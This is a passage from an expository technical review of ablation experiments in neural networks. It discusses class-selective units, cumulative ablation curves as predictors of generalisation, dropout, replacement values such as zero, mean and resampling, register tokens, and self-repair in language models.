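If the network correctly rejects nearly all the other scenes, a balanced accuracy of 81.4% means that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, since the average of 63 and 100 is about 81. On the same assumption, 64.0% corresponds to about 28% of ski resorts recognised, and 53.5% to about 7%. A fall of 17 points in balanced accuracy can therefore mean a fall of 35 points in the share of ski resorts recognised. This conversion doesn't work for the network with only 20 units left, because such a damaged network may call many other scenes ski resorts.

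The 20 units also help the classifier recognize scenes other than ski resorts. The loss of 0.7 points in overall accuracy amounts to about 256 points summed over the 365 classes. Ski resorts account for 56 of these by the same rough conversion, so most of the net loss fell on other scenes. Classes have to share units, because if each class has four most important units, that makes 1,460 places for only 512 units, or nearly three classes per unit. A unit for snow, for example, is useful for many kinds of scene. Bau and colleagues found that units important to many classes matched named concepts better than units important to one class or none.

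### How far the two findings agree

The total damage from removing a unit is separate from how that damage is spread over classes. In a classifier with 365 classes, removing one unit might lower accuracy on a single class by 36.5 points, while removing another might lower accuracy on every class by 0.1 points. Both removals lower overall accuracy by 0.1 points. A unit's selectivity may predict how the damage is spread without predicting the total, so the results of Morcos and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues can both be right. This settles one part of the dispute. A tiny drop in overall accuracy doesn't show that a network ignores a unit, and large image classifiers do use many of their selective units to recognise particular classes.

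Averaging across classes is a weaker explanation for the smaller networks. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten classes each, so a 23-point loss in one class would lower the average by 2.3 points, which is hard to miss. Yet removing many selective units from the MNIST network barely changed its accuracy. Those units may have been redundant, like A and B in the toy case of the bedroom classifier, or later layers may have given them little weight. The class-by-class experiments don't show which, because they used only networks with 365 or 1,000 classes.

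Removing units in groups gives more evidence that selective units are important in small networks. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) ranks the units of fully connected networks by measures such as class selectivity and removes them cumulatively, starting from either end of the ranking. If selective units matter more, accuracy should fall faster when they are removed first. Across whole networks, selectivity was again a poor guide to importance, but within a single layer the more selective units tended to be more important, at least in networks with rectifiers. The study therefore advises against comparing such scores across layers. These results fit the problem with depth in the CIFAR-10 correlation and weaken the case that selectivity is harmful.

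It doesn't refute that case, since ablating a finished network can't show whether it would have done better if training had discouraged selective units.

A concept can also appear in several classes. The snow unit in VGG-16 is important for classifying ski resorts and presumably other wintry scenes, so its class selectivity may well be modest. A low correlation between class selectivity and importance therefore does not show whether concept units are important.

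### Adversarial images

Adversarial attacks can also show which units a classifier relies on. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image's pixels, too small for a person to notice, computed to make the network misclassify the image. Bau and colleagues perturbed an image that VGG-16 had correctly classified as a ski resort until the network classified it as a bedroom. They then compared the units' activations before and after the change.

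The attack lowered the activations of the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees. It raised the activations of units for beds, sofas and people's heads in places where the picture contained no such objects. Across 1,000 attacked images with various wrong target classes, the units whose peak activation changed most were the ones that ablation had ranked as most important to the original and target classes.

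Some overlap is expected, because an attack has to change units that affect the answer. But the algorithm could have changed all 512 units slightly, and it had no information about which ones the researchers considered important. The largest changes still fell on the same few units, which supports the ablation ranking. This evidence is weaker than ablation, however, because nobody reset those units alone to see whether the classifier would give the right answer again.

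### Damage in detection transformers

Later work has moved from convolutional networks to transformers, where the choice of measure matters just as much. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and treats each patch as a token. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) covers DETR and two successors, Deformable DETR and DINO, all of which find objects in a picture. Each network draws a box around every object and names it, so the researchers scored the boxes and the names separately.

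They set randomly chosen groups of weights to zero in the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and made 100 random choices at each level of damage. In one type of attention layer in DETR, removing half the weights lowered the score for the boxes by 26 points, while the naming of objects had stayed stable at every lower level of damage. Removing 30% of the weights from just one of these layers slightly improved the naming. A combined score would have obscured this difference, much as overall accuracy hid the classifier's lost ability to recognize youth hostels.

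DINO was by far the most robust of the three. Deleting one of its inputs, a set of learned numbers called content queries, from the trained network raised the naming score by about 1.2 points. Hütten and colleagues then trained DINO with these queries fixed at zero. It named objects a little better than a normally trained version (86.9% against 85.5%) and placed the boxes a little worse (81.1% against 81.6%). Both experiments suggest that the component was close to dispensable. But the researchers chose their ablation targets at random, so the study can't show whether a selective unit matters more than others.

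### Choosing units by their contribution

Testing every unit by ablation is slow in a large network, and researchers would like to know in advance which ones to remove. Activation is the obvious guide, but a unit may be highly active while later layers ignore it. A better candidate is the unit's contribution to the output. In its simplest form this is

contribution = activation × gradient

where the gradient says how much the output would change if the unit's activation rose slightly. A unit with an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0 contributes nothing. A unit with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 3 contributes 6, and one with an activation of 5 and a gradient of −1 contributes −5, which means that it counts against the answer.

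In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) compared the two guides in ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier. They used a more careful version of the formula, which averages the gradient over ten steps from a blank baseline to the real picture. This gave each channel's contribution to the network's top answer for each picture. A small additional network then learned, without class labels, to describe these lists of contributions as sums of a few recurring patterns, called modes. To target a class, the researchers found the mode that best tracked it and removed the channels with the most weight in that mode. They did the same with modes learned from activations.

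With the contribution modes, removing fewer channels was enough to wipe out accuracy on a class, and keeping only the chosen channels also preserved that accuracy better. For "black widow", a spider, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on the class and left other classes largely unaffected. The researchers learned the modes and measured the damage on the same images, which may make both methods look more effective than they are. This shouldn't favour one method over the other, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the measured size of the effects.

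Choosing units by contribution also worked better than choosing them by activation in a vision transformer, ViT-B, though the effects were weaker. Removing an entire feed-forward block or attention layer from it lowers its performance by only about 10%, because the list of numbers for each token carries information past the missing part. When Melander and colleagues removed entries from that list, choosing them by contribution was clearly better, especially in late layers. In the deeper half of the network, removing the entries chosen by activation hurt other classes more than the intended one. Some entries that were strongly active for a class seem to have lowered the network's score for that class.

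In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with far fewer neurons, just one from the feed-forward block of each layer. Their method raises the chosen neurons together from zero to their actual values and adds up the gradients of the correct class's probability along the way. It goes through the layers in order, picking the neuron in each that makes this joint score largest. The other methods picked the most active neuron in each layer or used an older gradient-based score. The researchers chose neurons separately for each image, set them to zero and recorded the change in accuracy.

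| Vision transformer | Most active neurons | Older gradient-based score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | +0.07% | −0.50% | −2.40% |
| ViT-B-32 | −0.15% | −1.24% | −3.81% |
| ViT-L-32 | +0.16% | −1.41% | −5.28% |
| MAE-B-16 | −2.80% | −15.67% | −26.50% |

Removing the most active neurons had almost no effect in three of the four networks. Doubling the values of the neurons with the best joint score raised accuracy by 2% to 7%, while doubling those of the most active neurons lowered it slightly. This can't be used to build a better classifier, because the method needs the correct answer to choose the neurons.

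The results of both studies favour contribution scores, as expected. The gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in a unit, so a contribution score estimates the effect of ablating that unit with little computation. The estimate can be wrong when a large change has a different effect from a small one, or when another unit duplicates the one removed, so ablation is still needed to check it.

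The comparison in the table also puts activation at a disadvantage. A neuron may have the highest activation in its layer because it is highly active for every picture, in which case we learn little about this picture from its activation. It makes more sense to compare a neuron with its own usual level. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) starts from neurons whose activation on a picture is in the top 1% of their own activations over all pictures. For each one, it looks for neurons in the next layer that weaken when the first is set to zero and that respond strongly to many of the same pictures, then repeats this layer by layer.

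In ResNet-50, removing all the neurons found this way lowered the average output score, before conversion to a probability, from 17.2 to 6.4 over 100 test pictures. Removing the same number of neurons at random left it at 15.7, and removing that many from outside the set left it at 16.1. A search can therefore start with activation, without gradients or class labels, and still find critical units. But Kwon and colleagues also use small ablations between layers, so their result doesn't show what activation could achieve alone.

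## Removing units at random to test generalisation

The experiments so far removed chosen units to learn what those units do. Removing units at random measures how well the whole network tolerates losing them, though it reveals little about any one unit. Morcos and colleagues found that networks that tolerate this better also tend to generalise better, meaning they more accurately classify examples they weren't trained on.

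### The cumulative ablation curve

Researchers put the units of one or more layers in random order, then set them to zero a few at a time, measuring accuracy after each step, until all are zero. The cumulative ablation curve plots accuracy against the share of units removed. It starts at the accuracy of the intact network and ends at chance, because a network with a whole layer at zero gives the same answer for every input. Some orders happen to remove important units early, so Morcos and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten different orders.

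The area under the curve reduces it to one number. Take two networks that sort pictures into ten classes:

| Share of units removed | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2/3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| All | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If straight lines join the points, the area over each third is the average of the accuracies at its two ends, divided by 3. The first network's area is (0.95 + 0.75 + 0.35) / 3, or 0.68, and the second's is (0.75 + 0.35 + 0.15) / 3, or 0.42. Both networks are perfect when intact and useless when every unit is removed, so the difference in area comes entirely from their accuracies in between.

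### Memorising networks

Morcos and colleagues expected removing random units to do more harm to a network that memorises its training data than to one that generalises. A network that stores the label of each training picture separately must hold more information than one that learns a pattern connecting pictures with labels. It should therefore use more of its capacity, and so more of its units, which makes a unit removed at random more likely to be one that it needs. The argument assumes that the memorising network uses a sizeable share of its capacity, since a huge network might memorise a small dataset with only a few units.

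To test this, they used the memorising networks, which they had trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with some or all of the labels shuffled. A network can't generalise from shuffled labels to new images, so they measured accuracy on the training images. They ablated units in every layer of the MNIST network but only in the last three layers of the other two. On all three datasets, accuracy fell faster in networks trained on shuffled labels than in those trained on true ones, although more shuffling didn't always mean a steeper fall.

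Ablation disturbs a layer only along the directions of its units. To disturb it in other directions, the researchers added random noise to all the units at once, scaled to how much each unit's activation normally varies. The networks trained on shuffled labels were again more sensitive on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, so their fragility is not specific to single units.

Unlike ordinary training data, shuffled labels force a network to memorise. Morcos and colleagues therefore trained 200 networks of the same design on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, varying only the random starting weights, the order of the pictures and the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. The five networks that generalised best tolerated ablation better than the five that generalised worst.

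Across all 200, a smaller area went with a larger generalisation error, but the points formed clusters with a jump between them. The researchers suggest that training may have reached only a limited variety of solutions, though they did not establish this as the cause. The relationship also appeared within clusters, so the jump doesn't fully explain it.

Later work suggests that memorising and finding structure can overlap. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examines networks trained on reasoning tasks with some wrong labels. Memorising the wrong answers relied on the same computations that produced the right ones, and the memorised information was spread over many neurons. Randomly ablating neurons in such a network may well damage both abilities at once. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) ranks the neurons of networks trained on arithmetic by importance and tests whether the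 top ones can generalise without the rest.

Ablating only the last three layers may also miss part of what a network has memorised. Maini and colleagues (2023), as summarised in *FairDropout* (2025), looked for the smallest number of neurons needed to change a prediction and found that memorisation can occur at any depth. Some early studies had located it mainly in late layers.

### Predicting test accuracy without test data

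Researchers normally hold back some labelled examples to decide when to stop training and which settings to use. If the ablation curve measured on the training images could guide these decisions, researchers could train on all their labelled data.

Morcos and colleagues tried both uses. In an MNIST network, the area began to fall when the test loss began to diverge from the training loss, which is the usual sign of overfitting, where a network learns quirks of its training examples. A researcher could therefore have used the fall in area to decide when to stop training, without looking at any test data. In a CIFAR-10 network, the area and the test loss had a Spearman correlation of −0.728 over the course of training.

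To test whether the area could guide the choice of settings, they trained two CIFAR-10 networks for each of 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size. The correlation between area and test accuracy was 0.914. They then repeatedly drew 48 of the combinations at random and picked the one with the largest area. It was the most accurate of the 48 in 13% of draws, one of the top five in 83% and one of the top ten in 98%. A random pick would succeed about 2%, 10% and 21% of the time. On average, the chosen setting was only 1 percentage point less accurate than the best one.

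These were proof-of-principle experiments on small datasets. The ImageNet experiment compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on shuffled ones. It did not test whether the area under the curve could be used to choose between networks trained on true labels. The curve starts at training accuracy, so fitting the training images poorly is enough to reduce a network's area. The fairest comparisons are therefore between networks that all fit their training images almost perfectly.

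The results are also only correlations. Learning rate and batch size may affect both the area and the test accuracy. If so, making a network more tolerant of ablation by some other means might not improve its test accuracy.

### Dropout and batch normalisation

Dropout sets a random share of a network's units to zero at each training step, so that the network learns to work without them. Morcos and colleagues argue that a memorising network can get around this by storing the same information in several units, because it will rarely lose all the copies at once, but that training does not encourage more copies than the dropout rate requires.

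Suppose a large layer has three copies. If 20% of the units are removed at random, the chance of losing all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The chance rises to about 22% when 60% are removed and about 51% when 80% are removed. The copies therefore protect the network against the level of damage it had in training, but not against much higher levels.

The experiments fit this account, though they don't show the copies directly. The researchers trained MNIST networks on true or shuffled labels, with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Ablating units barely lowered any network's training accuracy until the fraction removed exceeded the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that point, networks trained on shuffled labels deteriorated much faster than those trained on true labels, which were about equally robust at all three dropout rates. Dropout did make memorising harder, since the networks with shuffled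 labels took longer to train and fitted the labels less well at higher rates.

CIFAR-10 networks trained with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, were consistently more robust to cumulative ablation than networks trained without it. Their units also had much lower class selectivity but higher mutual information with the class labels, so a typical unit carried information about several classes.

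Zhou and colleagues found smaller drops in class accuracy with both techniques, which also suggests that information about individual classes was spread over more units. For the dropout test, they switched off half the channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer at each training step. If the copying argument is right, the drops in that layer should be smaller, because the network had learned to do without half of the layer's 256 units, and losing one is a far smaller change.

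Dropout also greatly reduced the number of units that matched a named concept. It lowered overall accuracy by 2%, so the network generalised slightly worse even though its last convolutional layer relied less on any one unit. In the layer below, which had no dropout, ablating single units did more harm than before. The network had partly moved its dependence on single units to that layer.

In *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*, Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019) permanently deleted whole filters at several points in training and let the networks recover. Networks that lost more accuracy immediately after each deletion tended to end up with better test accuracy. The correlation between stability (how little accuracy fell after a deletion) and final test accuracy was −0.73 for VGG11 and −0.43 for ResNet18. Very severe damage stopped helping.

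This is consistent with the finding that robust networks generalise better, because here the units are deleted before the network has finished learning. Bartoldson and colleagues think the deletions act like noise, which pushes training towards solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect.

### Removing the most active units first

The order in which units are removed can reverse the result. In *Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity*, Zhao and Zhang (2021) ranked a layer's units by their activity on the training images of one class. They removed units from the most active down, then restored the network and removed them from the least active up. Networks that generalised well were more sensitive to losing their most active units.

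Suppose recognising a class depends on the 20 most active of 100 units in one network and on the 60 most active in another. If we remove five units at random, the chance that none of them is needed for the class is about 32% in the first network and less than 1% in the second. The first network therefore looks more robust in this test, but removing its 20 most active units would destroy its ability to recognise the class, while removing the 20 most active from the second would leave 40 of the units it uses. A network that generalises well can therefore depend heavily on a few units for each class, as the scene classifier did for ski resorts, and still perform well when units are removed at random.

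Zhao and Zhang turned the two curves into a score for how few units a class needs. Let M be the number of units in the layer, a the number of most active units whose removal brings accuracy down to chance, and b the number of least active units removed when accuracy is at its highest. Then

score = (a + M − b) / 2M

With 100 units, the score is 0.2 when a = 20 and b = 80, and 0.6 when a = 60 and b = 40. The researchers averaged the score over all classes and combined it with the area between the two curves in a linear formula for the generalisation gap (training accuracy minus test accuracy).

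They tested the formula on 80 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, with anything from none to all of the labels randomised. When they fitted the formula to 72 of the networks, its estimates had a correlation of 0.979 with the true gaps. The correlation was 0.75 for a rival method based on margins, which measure how far training examples lie from the point where the network would change its answer. On the remaining eight networks, the reported errors imply that the ablation formula was typically off by about 5 percentage points and the margin method by about 25. Fitting the formula requires networks whose test accuracy is already known, so it still depends on some held-out data.

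The score also had a correlation of 0.998 with the gap in five ImageNet networks trained on true labels. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because training accuracy alone has a correlation of about 0.98 with the gap in the same networks, going by the accuracies that Zhao and Zhang report.

### Later use and rival predictors

Researchers seem to have made little use of the area under the random ablation curve since 2018. One paper that did is *AL2* (El Helou, Dümbgen and Süsstrunk, 2020), which used it to evaluate a training method that penalises large activations and increases the penalty with each pass through the data. They trained networks on MNIST with 75% of the labels wrong. After 100 passes, an ordinary network still classified 84% of the test digits correctly, but its area was only 0.35. With the penalty, the figures were 95% and 0.78. The small area was an early sign that the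 ordinary network would get worse, as its test accuracy fell to 45% after another 100 passes, while the penalised network's was still 95%.

But the researchers must have scored the networks against the correct labels. A network that classifies the digits correctly matches only about a quarter of the labels when 75% of them are wrong, so it could not have an area of 0.78 on them. Someone with only the mislabelled data could not have run this test. Batch normalisation hardly changed the area here (0.35 with or without it), so the robustness it gave on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 doesn't extend to every case.

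In *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021) compared pruning robustness more closely with rival predictors of generalisation. They removed individual weights instead of units, and recorded the smallest share of weights a network could keep without its training loss rising by more than 10%. Their 324 CIFAR-10 networks differed in width, depth, dropout rate and other settings.

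The predictors were compared using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of networks that a predictor ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. The last column of the table averages the results from varying one setting at a time.

| Predictor | All networks | Only dropout rate varies | Average, one setting at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Speed of learning (sum of training losses) | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
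| Removing the smallest weights | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Removing random weights | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Adding noise to the weights | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.20 |

Removing random weights is the nearest equivalent to random unit ablation. It ranked about 79% of pairs correctly, mostly by distinguishing networks with different dropout rates. When only the width, the data augmentation or the weight decay varied, its tau was at most 0.07. Dropout trains a network to tolerate missing parts, so it may improve both robustness and generalisation without one causing the other. The other predictors in the table had the same weakness to varying degrees.

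Margins came out ahead here but well behind in Zhao and Zhang's experiment. The two collections of networks were very different, and only Zhao and Zhang's included networks trained on randomised labels. A high correlation in one collection, including the 0.914 from the CIFAR-10 settings, may therefore not hold in another.

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition that gave such predictors a shared test. Entrants used a trained network and its training data to predict how well the network would generalise. The winning entry combined a measure of how well the network separated the classes with the network's accuracy on blends of two training pictures from the same class.

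*Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (Schiff, Quanz and colleagues, 2021) extended this by varying the strength of the blend and summarising the whole accuracy curve, much as the ablation area does. On the competition's 550 networks, its scores beat the winner's on most of the eight tasks. Blending predicted the generalisation gap better than adding random noise did. Meaningful changes to the images may therefore be more informative than removing units at random, although the study did not test random unit ablation.

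Other recent measures leave the network intact. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) cites evidence that the rate at which independently trained networks disagree on new pictures closely tracks their generalisation error. This test needs new pictures but no labels. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) attaches an extra output to a layer and trains it to predict random labels, which it can do only if the layer preserves details of individual examples. Suppressing this kind of memorisation improved generalisation in some cases and worsened it in others, so even an accurate measure of memorisation would not always predict test accuracy.

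## How the replacement value and redundancy affect ablation results

Ablating a unit replaces its output with another value, which the next layer then processes. Most of the experiments described so far used zero, so part of the harm they recorded may come from the zero itself. An ablation can also understate how much a unit contributes, because other units carry the same information or because later layers make up for some of the loss.

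### Choosing a replacement value

Suppose a unit's activation, a, is 4, 5 or 6, each equally often, and a later unit computes max(0, a − 3). In normal use the later unit outputs 1, 2 or 3. A researcher who ablates the first unit could replace a in several ways:

- **Zero.** The later unit outputs 0 for every input, which never happens in normal use, so the layers after it may respond unpredictably.
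- **The mean.** With a fixed at 5, the later unit always outputs 2. Only the variation between inputs is gone.
- **A value from another input.** This is called resample ablation. The later unit's output is always a normal one, but often the wrong one. An input that should give 1 may give 3.

The average squared error in the later unit's output is about 4.7 when the ablated unit's value is replaced with zero, 0.7 with the mean and 1.3 with resampling. None of the three replacements depends on the current input, so they all remove the same information, and the errors differ only because of the values substituted.

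Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the harm ablation does into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information about the input that the component passed to later layers. Spoofing is the harm from false information inserted by the replacement value, which may make the network process the input as if it were a different one or create a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

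To keep spoofing low, they replace the component with the constant that does the least damage, a method they call optimal ablation:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[difference between the ablated and the intact network's predictions]

No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than the best constant. If replacements are drawn at random, the expected damage is the average of the damage each constant would do, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best one. In practice, Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. In the example above, the best constant for squared error is 5, the same as the mean, but the two can differ when later layers respond less evenly.

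They tested the method on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other something. The model has to supply the recipient's name. They ablated feed-forward blocks and attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. For the median component, replacing the output with zero did about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the best constant. Resampling did nearly six times as much damage as the best constant, and using the mean did three times as much.

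The best constant does the least damage in this comparison by definition, so the low damage doesn't show that it measures importance well. Better evidence is its agreement with a method that replaces a component's activation with its activation on the same sentence with different names. This keeps most of the sentence intact, which should limit spoofing. The ranking of components by optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking by this method, compared with 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero.

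Optimal ablation and mean ablation can both miss units that the network depends on. If a unit outputs 5 for every test input, replacing its output with 5 changes nothing, so the unit appears unimportant even if the network fails without it. These methods measure how much the network depends on the unit's variation over a particular set of inputs.

### When the mean does more damage than zero

Morcos and colleagues compared zero and the mean as replacement values in their CIFAR-10 networks. As they removed more units, setting them to their means did clearly more damage than setting them to zero, the opposite of the result in the worked example. They computed a separate mean for each position in a feature map. They used zero in the rest of their experiments and did not explain why the mean did more damage.

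Sparse activation is a possible explanation, though the experiments did not test it. A rectifier follows each layer in these networks except the last, so many units may output zero for most pictures. If a unit outputs 10 for one picture in ten and 0 for the others, its mean is 1, a value it never takes. Setting the unit to 0 changes its output for only one picture in ten, while setting it to 1 changes its output for all of them.

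The mean still has a slightly lower squared error here (9 against 10), so sparse activation explains the result only if many small false activations do more harm than a few large missing ones. That is plausible when hundreds of units are ablated together, because setting them all to their means adds faint traces of absent features to every picture. If this explanation is right, zero is safer for units that are usually at zero, and the mean is safer for units that are always active.

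### Register tokens in vision transformers

Many vision transformers have a summary token for the whole image in addition to one token for each patch. Large vision transformers also tend to store global information in the tokens of uninformative patches, which makes those tokens describe their patches less well. Register tokens are extra tokens that don't correspond to any patch and hold this global information instead.

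In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) examined DINOv3 and a version of DINOv2, each with four registers. After every block, they overwrote the registers with zeros, the mean for that layer over 5,000 images, random noise with the same mean and variance, or the registers of other images. They then used the network's final activations to name the main object in an image (classification) and to label what each patch shows (segmentation). The table gives accuracy for classification and average IoU for segmentation.

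| Registers replaced by | DINOv2, classification | DINOv2, segmentation | DINOv3, classification | DINOv3, segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact) | 67.3% | 71.3% | 62.0% | 78.5% |
| Zero | 48.4% | 61.7% | 25.4% | 47.6% |
| Mean | 67.0% | 71.6% | 62.1% | 78.6% |
| Noise | 67.0% | 71.5% | 62.0% | 78.6% |
| Another picture's registers | 67.8% | 71.2% | 62.0% | 78.6% |

A third task, matching patches between two pictures, gave the same pattern, as did larger versions of both networks. The replacements other than zeroing show that these tasks require only plausible values in the register positions. Zeroing alone would have wrongly suggested that the registers hold essential information about each picture.

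Two controls support this reading. Zeroing four randomly chosen patch tokens lowered classification accuracy by at most 1 point in the small networks, so zeroing four arbitrary tokens isn't enough to cause the damage. Replacing the summary token with its mean lowered accuracy to 0.1%, the same as replacing it with zero, so mean replacement can reveal that a network depends on a token's content when it does.

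The evidence is stronger for DINOv2 than for DINOv3, where the plausible replacements barely changed the patch activations (their cosine similarity to the originals was at least 0.998, where 1 means the same direction). DINOv3's registers may differ little from one image to the next. Parodi and colleagues also leave open whether register content matters for fine-tuning on a new task.

This study removed register tokens, each of which is a list of 384 numbers at one position in the small networks. Ablating a unit instead removes one channel or neuron at every position, so we can't use the size of the drop to estimate how much zeroing exaggerates the importance of a single unit. Unit ablations still need a control. When zero is far from a unit's normal values, a researcher should repeat the ablation with a plausible value before concluding that the network depends on the unit's information.

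### Redundant units and retraining

Redundancy can hide a unit's importance, as it did for the two bed units in the toy classifier. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) looked for redundancy in a digit-reading network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units. They removed units from the first hidden layer one at a time and in pairs. Removing one pair made the network misread more than half of the sixes, although it had read those same sixes correctly when either unit was removed alone.

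Two units can carry different information even if the network fails only when both are removed. Suppose a network answers "six" when its evidence adds up to at least 2, and three units each add 1 for a different part of the digit. Removing one unit leaves 2, so the answer stays the same. Removing two leaves 1, and the network gets the digit wrong, though no unit is a copy of another. To tell this case from one where the units are copies, a researcher also has to look at what the units respond to.

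Meyes and colleagues also tested whether further training could repair the damage. They used VGG-19, a 19-layer ImageNet classifier, and separately tested the two layers where ablation did the most harm. They removed a random quarter of a layer's filters, retrained the network with the layers nearer the input frozen, and repeated the process. Later rounds could pick filters that were already removed, so each round removed about a quarter of those that remained.

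By the end, about 80% of the layer's filters were gone, but top-five accuracy (how often the right class is among the network's five best guesses) was within 4 percentage points of the original. Accuracy recovered mostly during the first pass through the training data.

The drop in performance before retraining shows that the network was using the removed filters, but the rest of the network learned to compensate for most of the loss. This recovery doesn't show that a network with so few filters could have learned the task from the start, because every other layer was already trained when retraining began.

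### Self-repair in language models

Some language models immediately compensate for part of an ablation, without retraining. Researchers measure this by comparing a component's direct and total effects on the score the model gives a possible next token. The model's final step computes this score from a list of numbers that its layers have built up for the current token. The direct effect is the amount the component's own addition to that list contributes to the score. The total effect is how much the score changes when a researcher ablates the component and lets all later layers respond.

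In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts in Chinchilla 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. One would expect it to be at least as large, since later layers also lose an input. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as the sport an athlete played, and replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts.

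When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the score of the leading token. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in the score. The model was trained without dropout, so training with missing parts can't explain the result. McGrath and colleagues warn that a component can be important even if ablating it has a small effect, and they relate this to earlier studies, including the one by Morcos and colleagues. However, their own evidence comes only from a language model.

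Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads in several families of models, on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in score − change in direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair was incomplete on average, but it varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the score ended up higher than before the ablation.

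Part of this self-repair needs no response from any other head or neuron. Before computing the scores, the model divides the list of numbers by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually reduces that size, so everything else counts for more after the division. Suppose the correct token scores 20, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and the rescaling enlarges the rest by 2%. Removing the head then gives a score of (20 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 19.89, a fall of 0.11 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this rescaling.

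The replacement value matters here too. For one head in Pythia-160M, rescaling enlarged the remaining scores on 91% of the tokens studied when the head's output was replaced with a resampled value, 99% with the mean and 100% with zero. For another head, zeroing could raise the correct token's score even where the head had been adding to it. Zeroing can therefore hide an attention head's importance, although it exaggerated the importance of the registers.

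Some later work questions whether "repair" is the right word. Suppose a head adds 5 to a score and a later neuron always subtracts 40% of what the head adds. The head's net contribution is 3, so removing it lowers the score by 3 instead of 5. This looks like a repair of 2, although the neuron follows the same rule as before. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that compensation is fixed opposition of this kind, which stops when the opposed component is ablated, and supports this with tests on GPT-2 small and four instruction-tuned models.

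*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of opposition in intact models. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers partly reversed each other's additions. Doubling a layer's addition strengthened the reversal. When the researchers removed the addition, the next layer instead tended to write in the same direction as the removed addition, most strongly in early layers. This could be a backup or a contribution that the opposition had been masking. The researchers also caution that such interventions put the model in states it never reaches in normal use.

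Reduced suppression by later heads and increased contribution from backup heads may occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment that removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. Suppression by later heads fell almost to zero, while the contribution from backup heads grew. Cutting only the removed heads' direct input to selected backup heads did not reproduce the backup response, so a fixed reaction to that input can't be the whole explanation.

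Testing components one at a time will miss a backup that contributes only after another component is removed. Testing every combination is rarely feasible, since a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs and more than 22 million triples. To reduce the compute needed, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the components already known to matter, then ranks the others by how much their own ablation effects have grown. In GPT-2 small, this method found the backup heads that earlier work had documented for the task of supplying the recipient's name.

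### What an ablation result should report

A report of an ablation should give the replacement value and, if that value is a mean, the inputs used to compute it. Reporting results for both zero and a plausible value is better, because if the results agree, the replacement is less likely to have caused the damage.

An ablation experiment also needs a baseline, which is the average damage from removing several random sets of the same number of units from the same layer. Without it, a large drop may show only that the layer is sensitive to losing any units. Ablating rotated directions separately compares units with mixtures of units.

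Ablating a single unit can support a claim that the unit matters, but a claim that it doesn't matter requires ablating sets of units. Researchers should report how they chose the sets and measure the damage on inputs they didn't use to choose them.

Finally, ablation studies should break down their results by class or, for a language model, by behaviour. In the digit network, removing either of two units lowered overall accuracy by a similar amount (11.6 and 14.6 points), but the first removal mainly affected ones, while the second affected ones, sixes and nines. Removing a third unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on fives by 5.7.

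## Training networks with more or less selective units

Using plausible replacement values and removing units in groups make ablation more reliable, but ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units. Testing that requires changing how selective the units become during training.

### A penalty on selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos did this by adding the class selectivity index to the loss:

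loss = cross-entropy − α × mean selectivity

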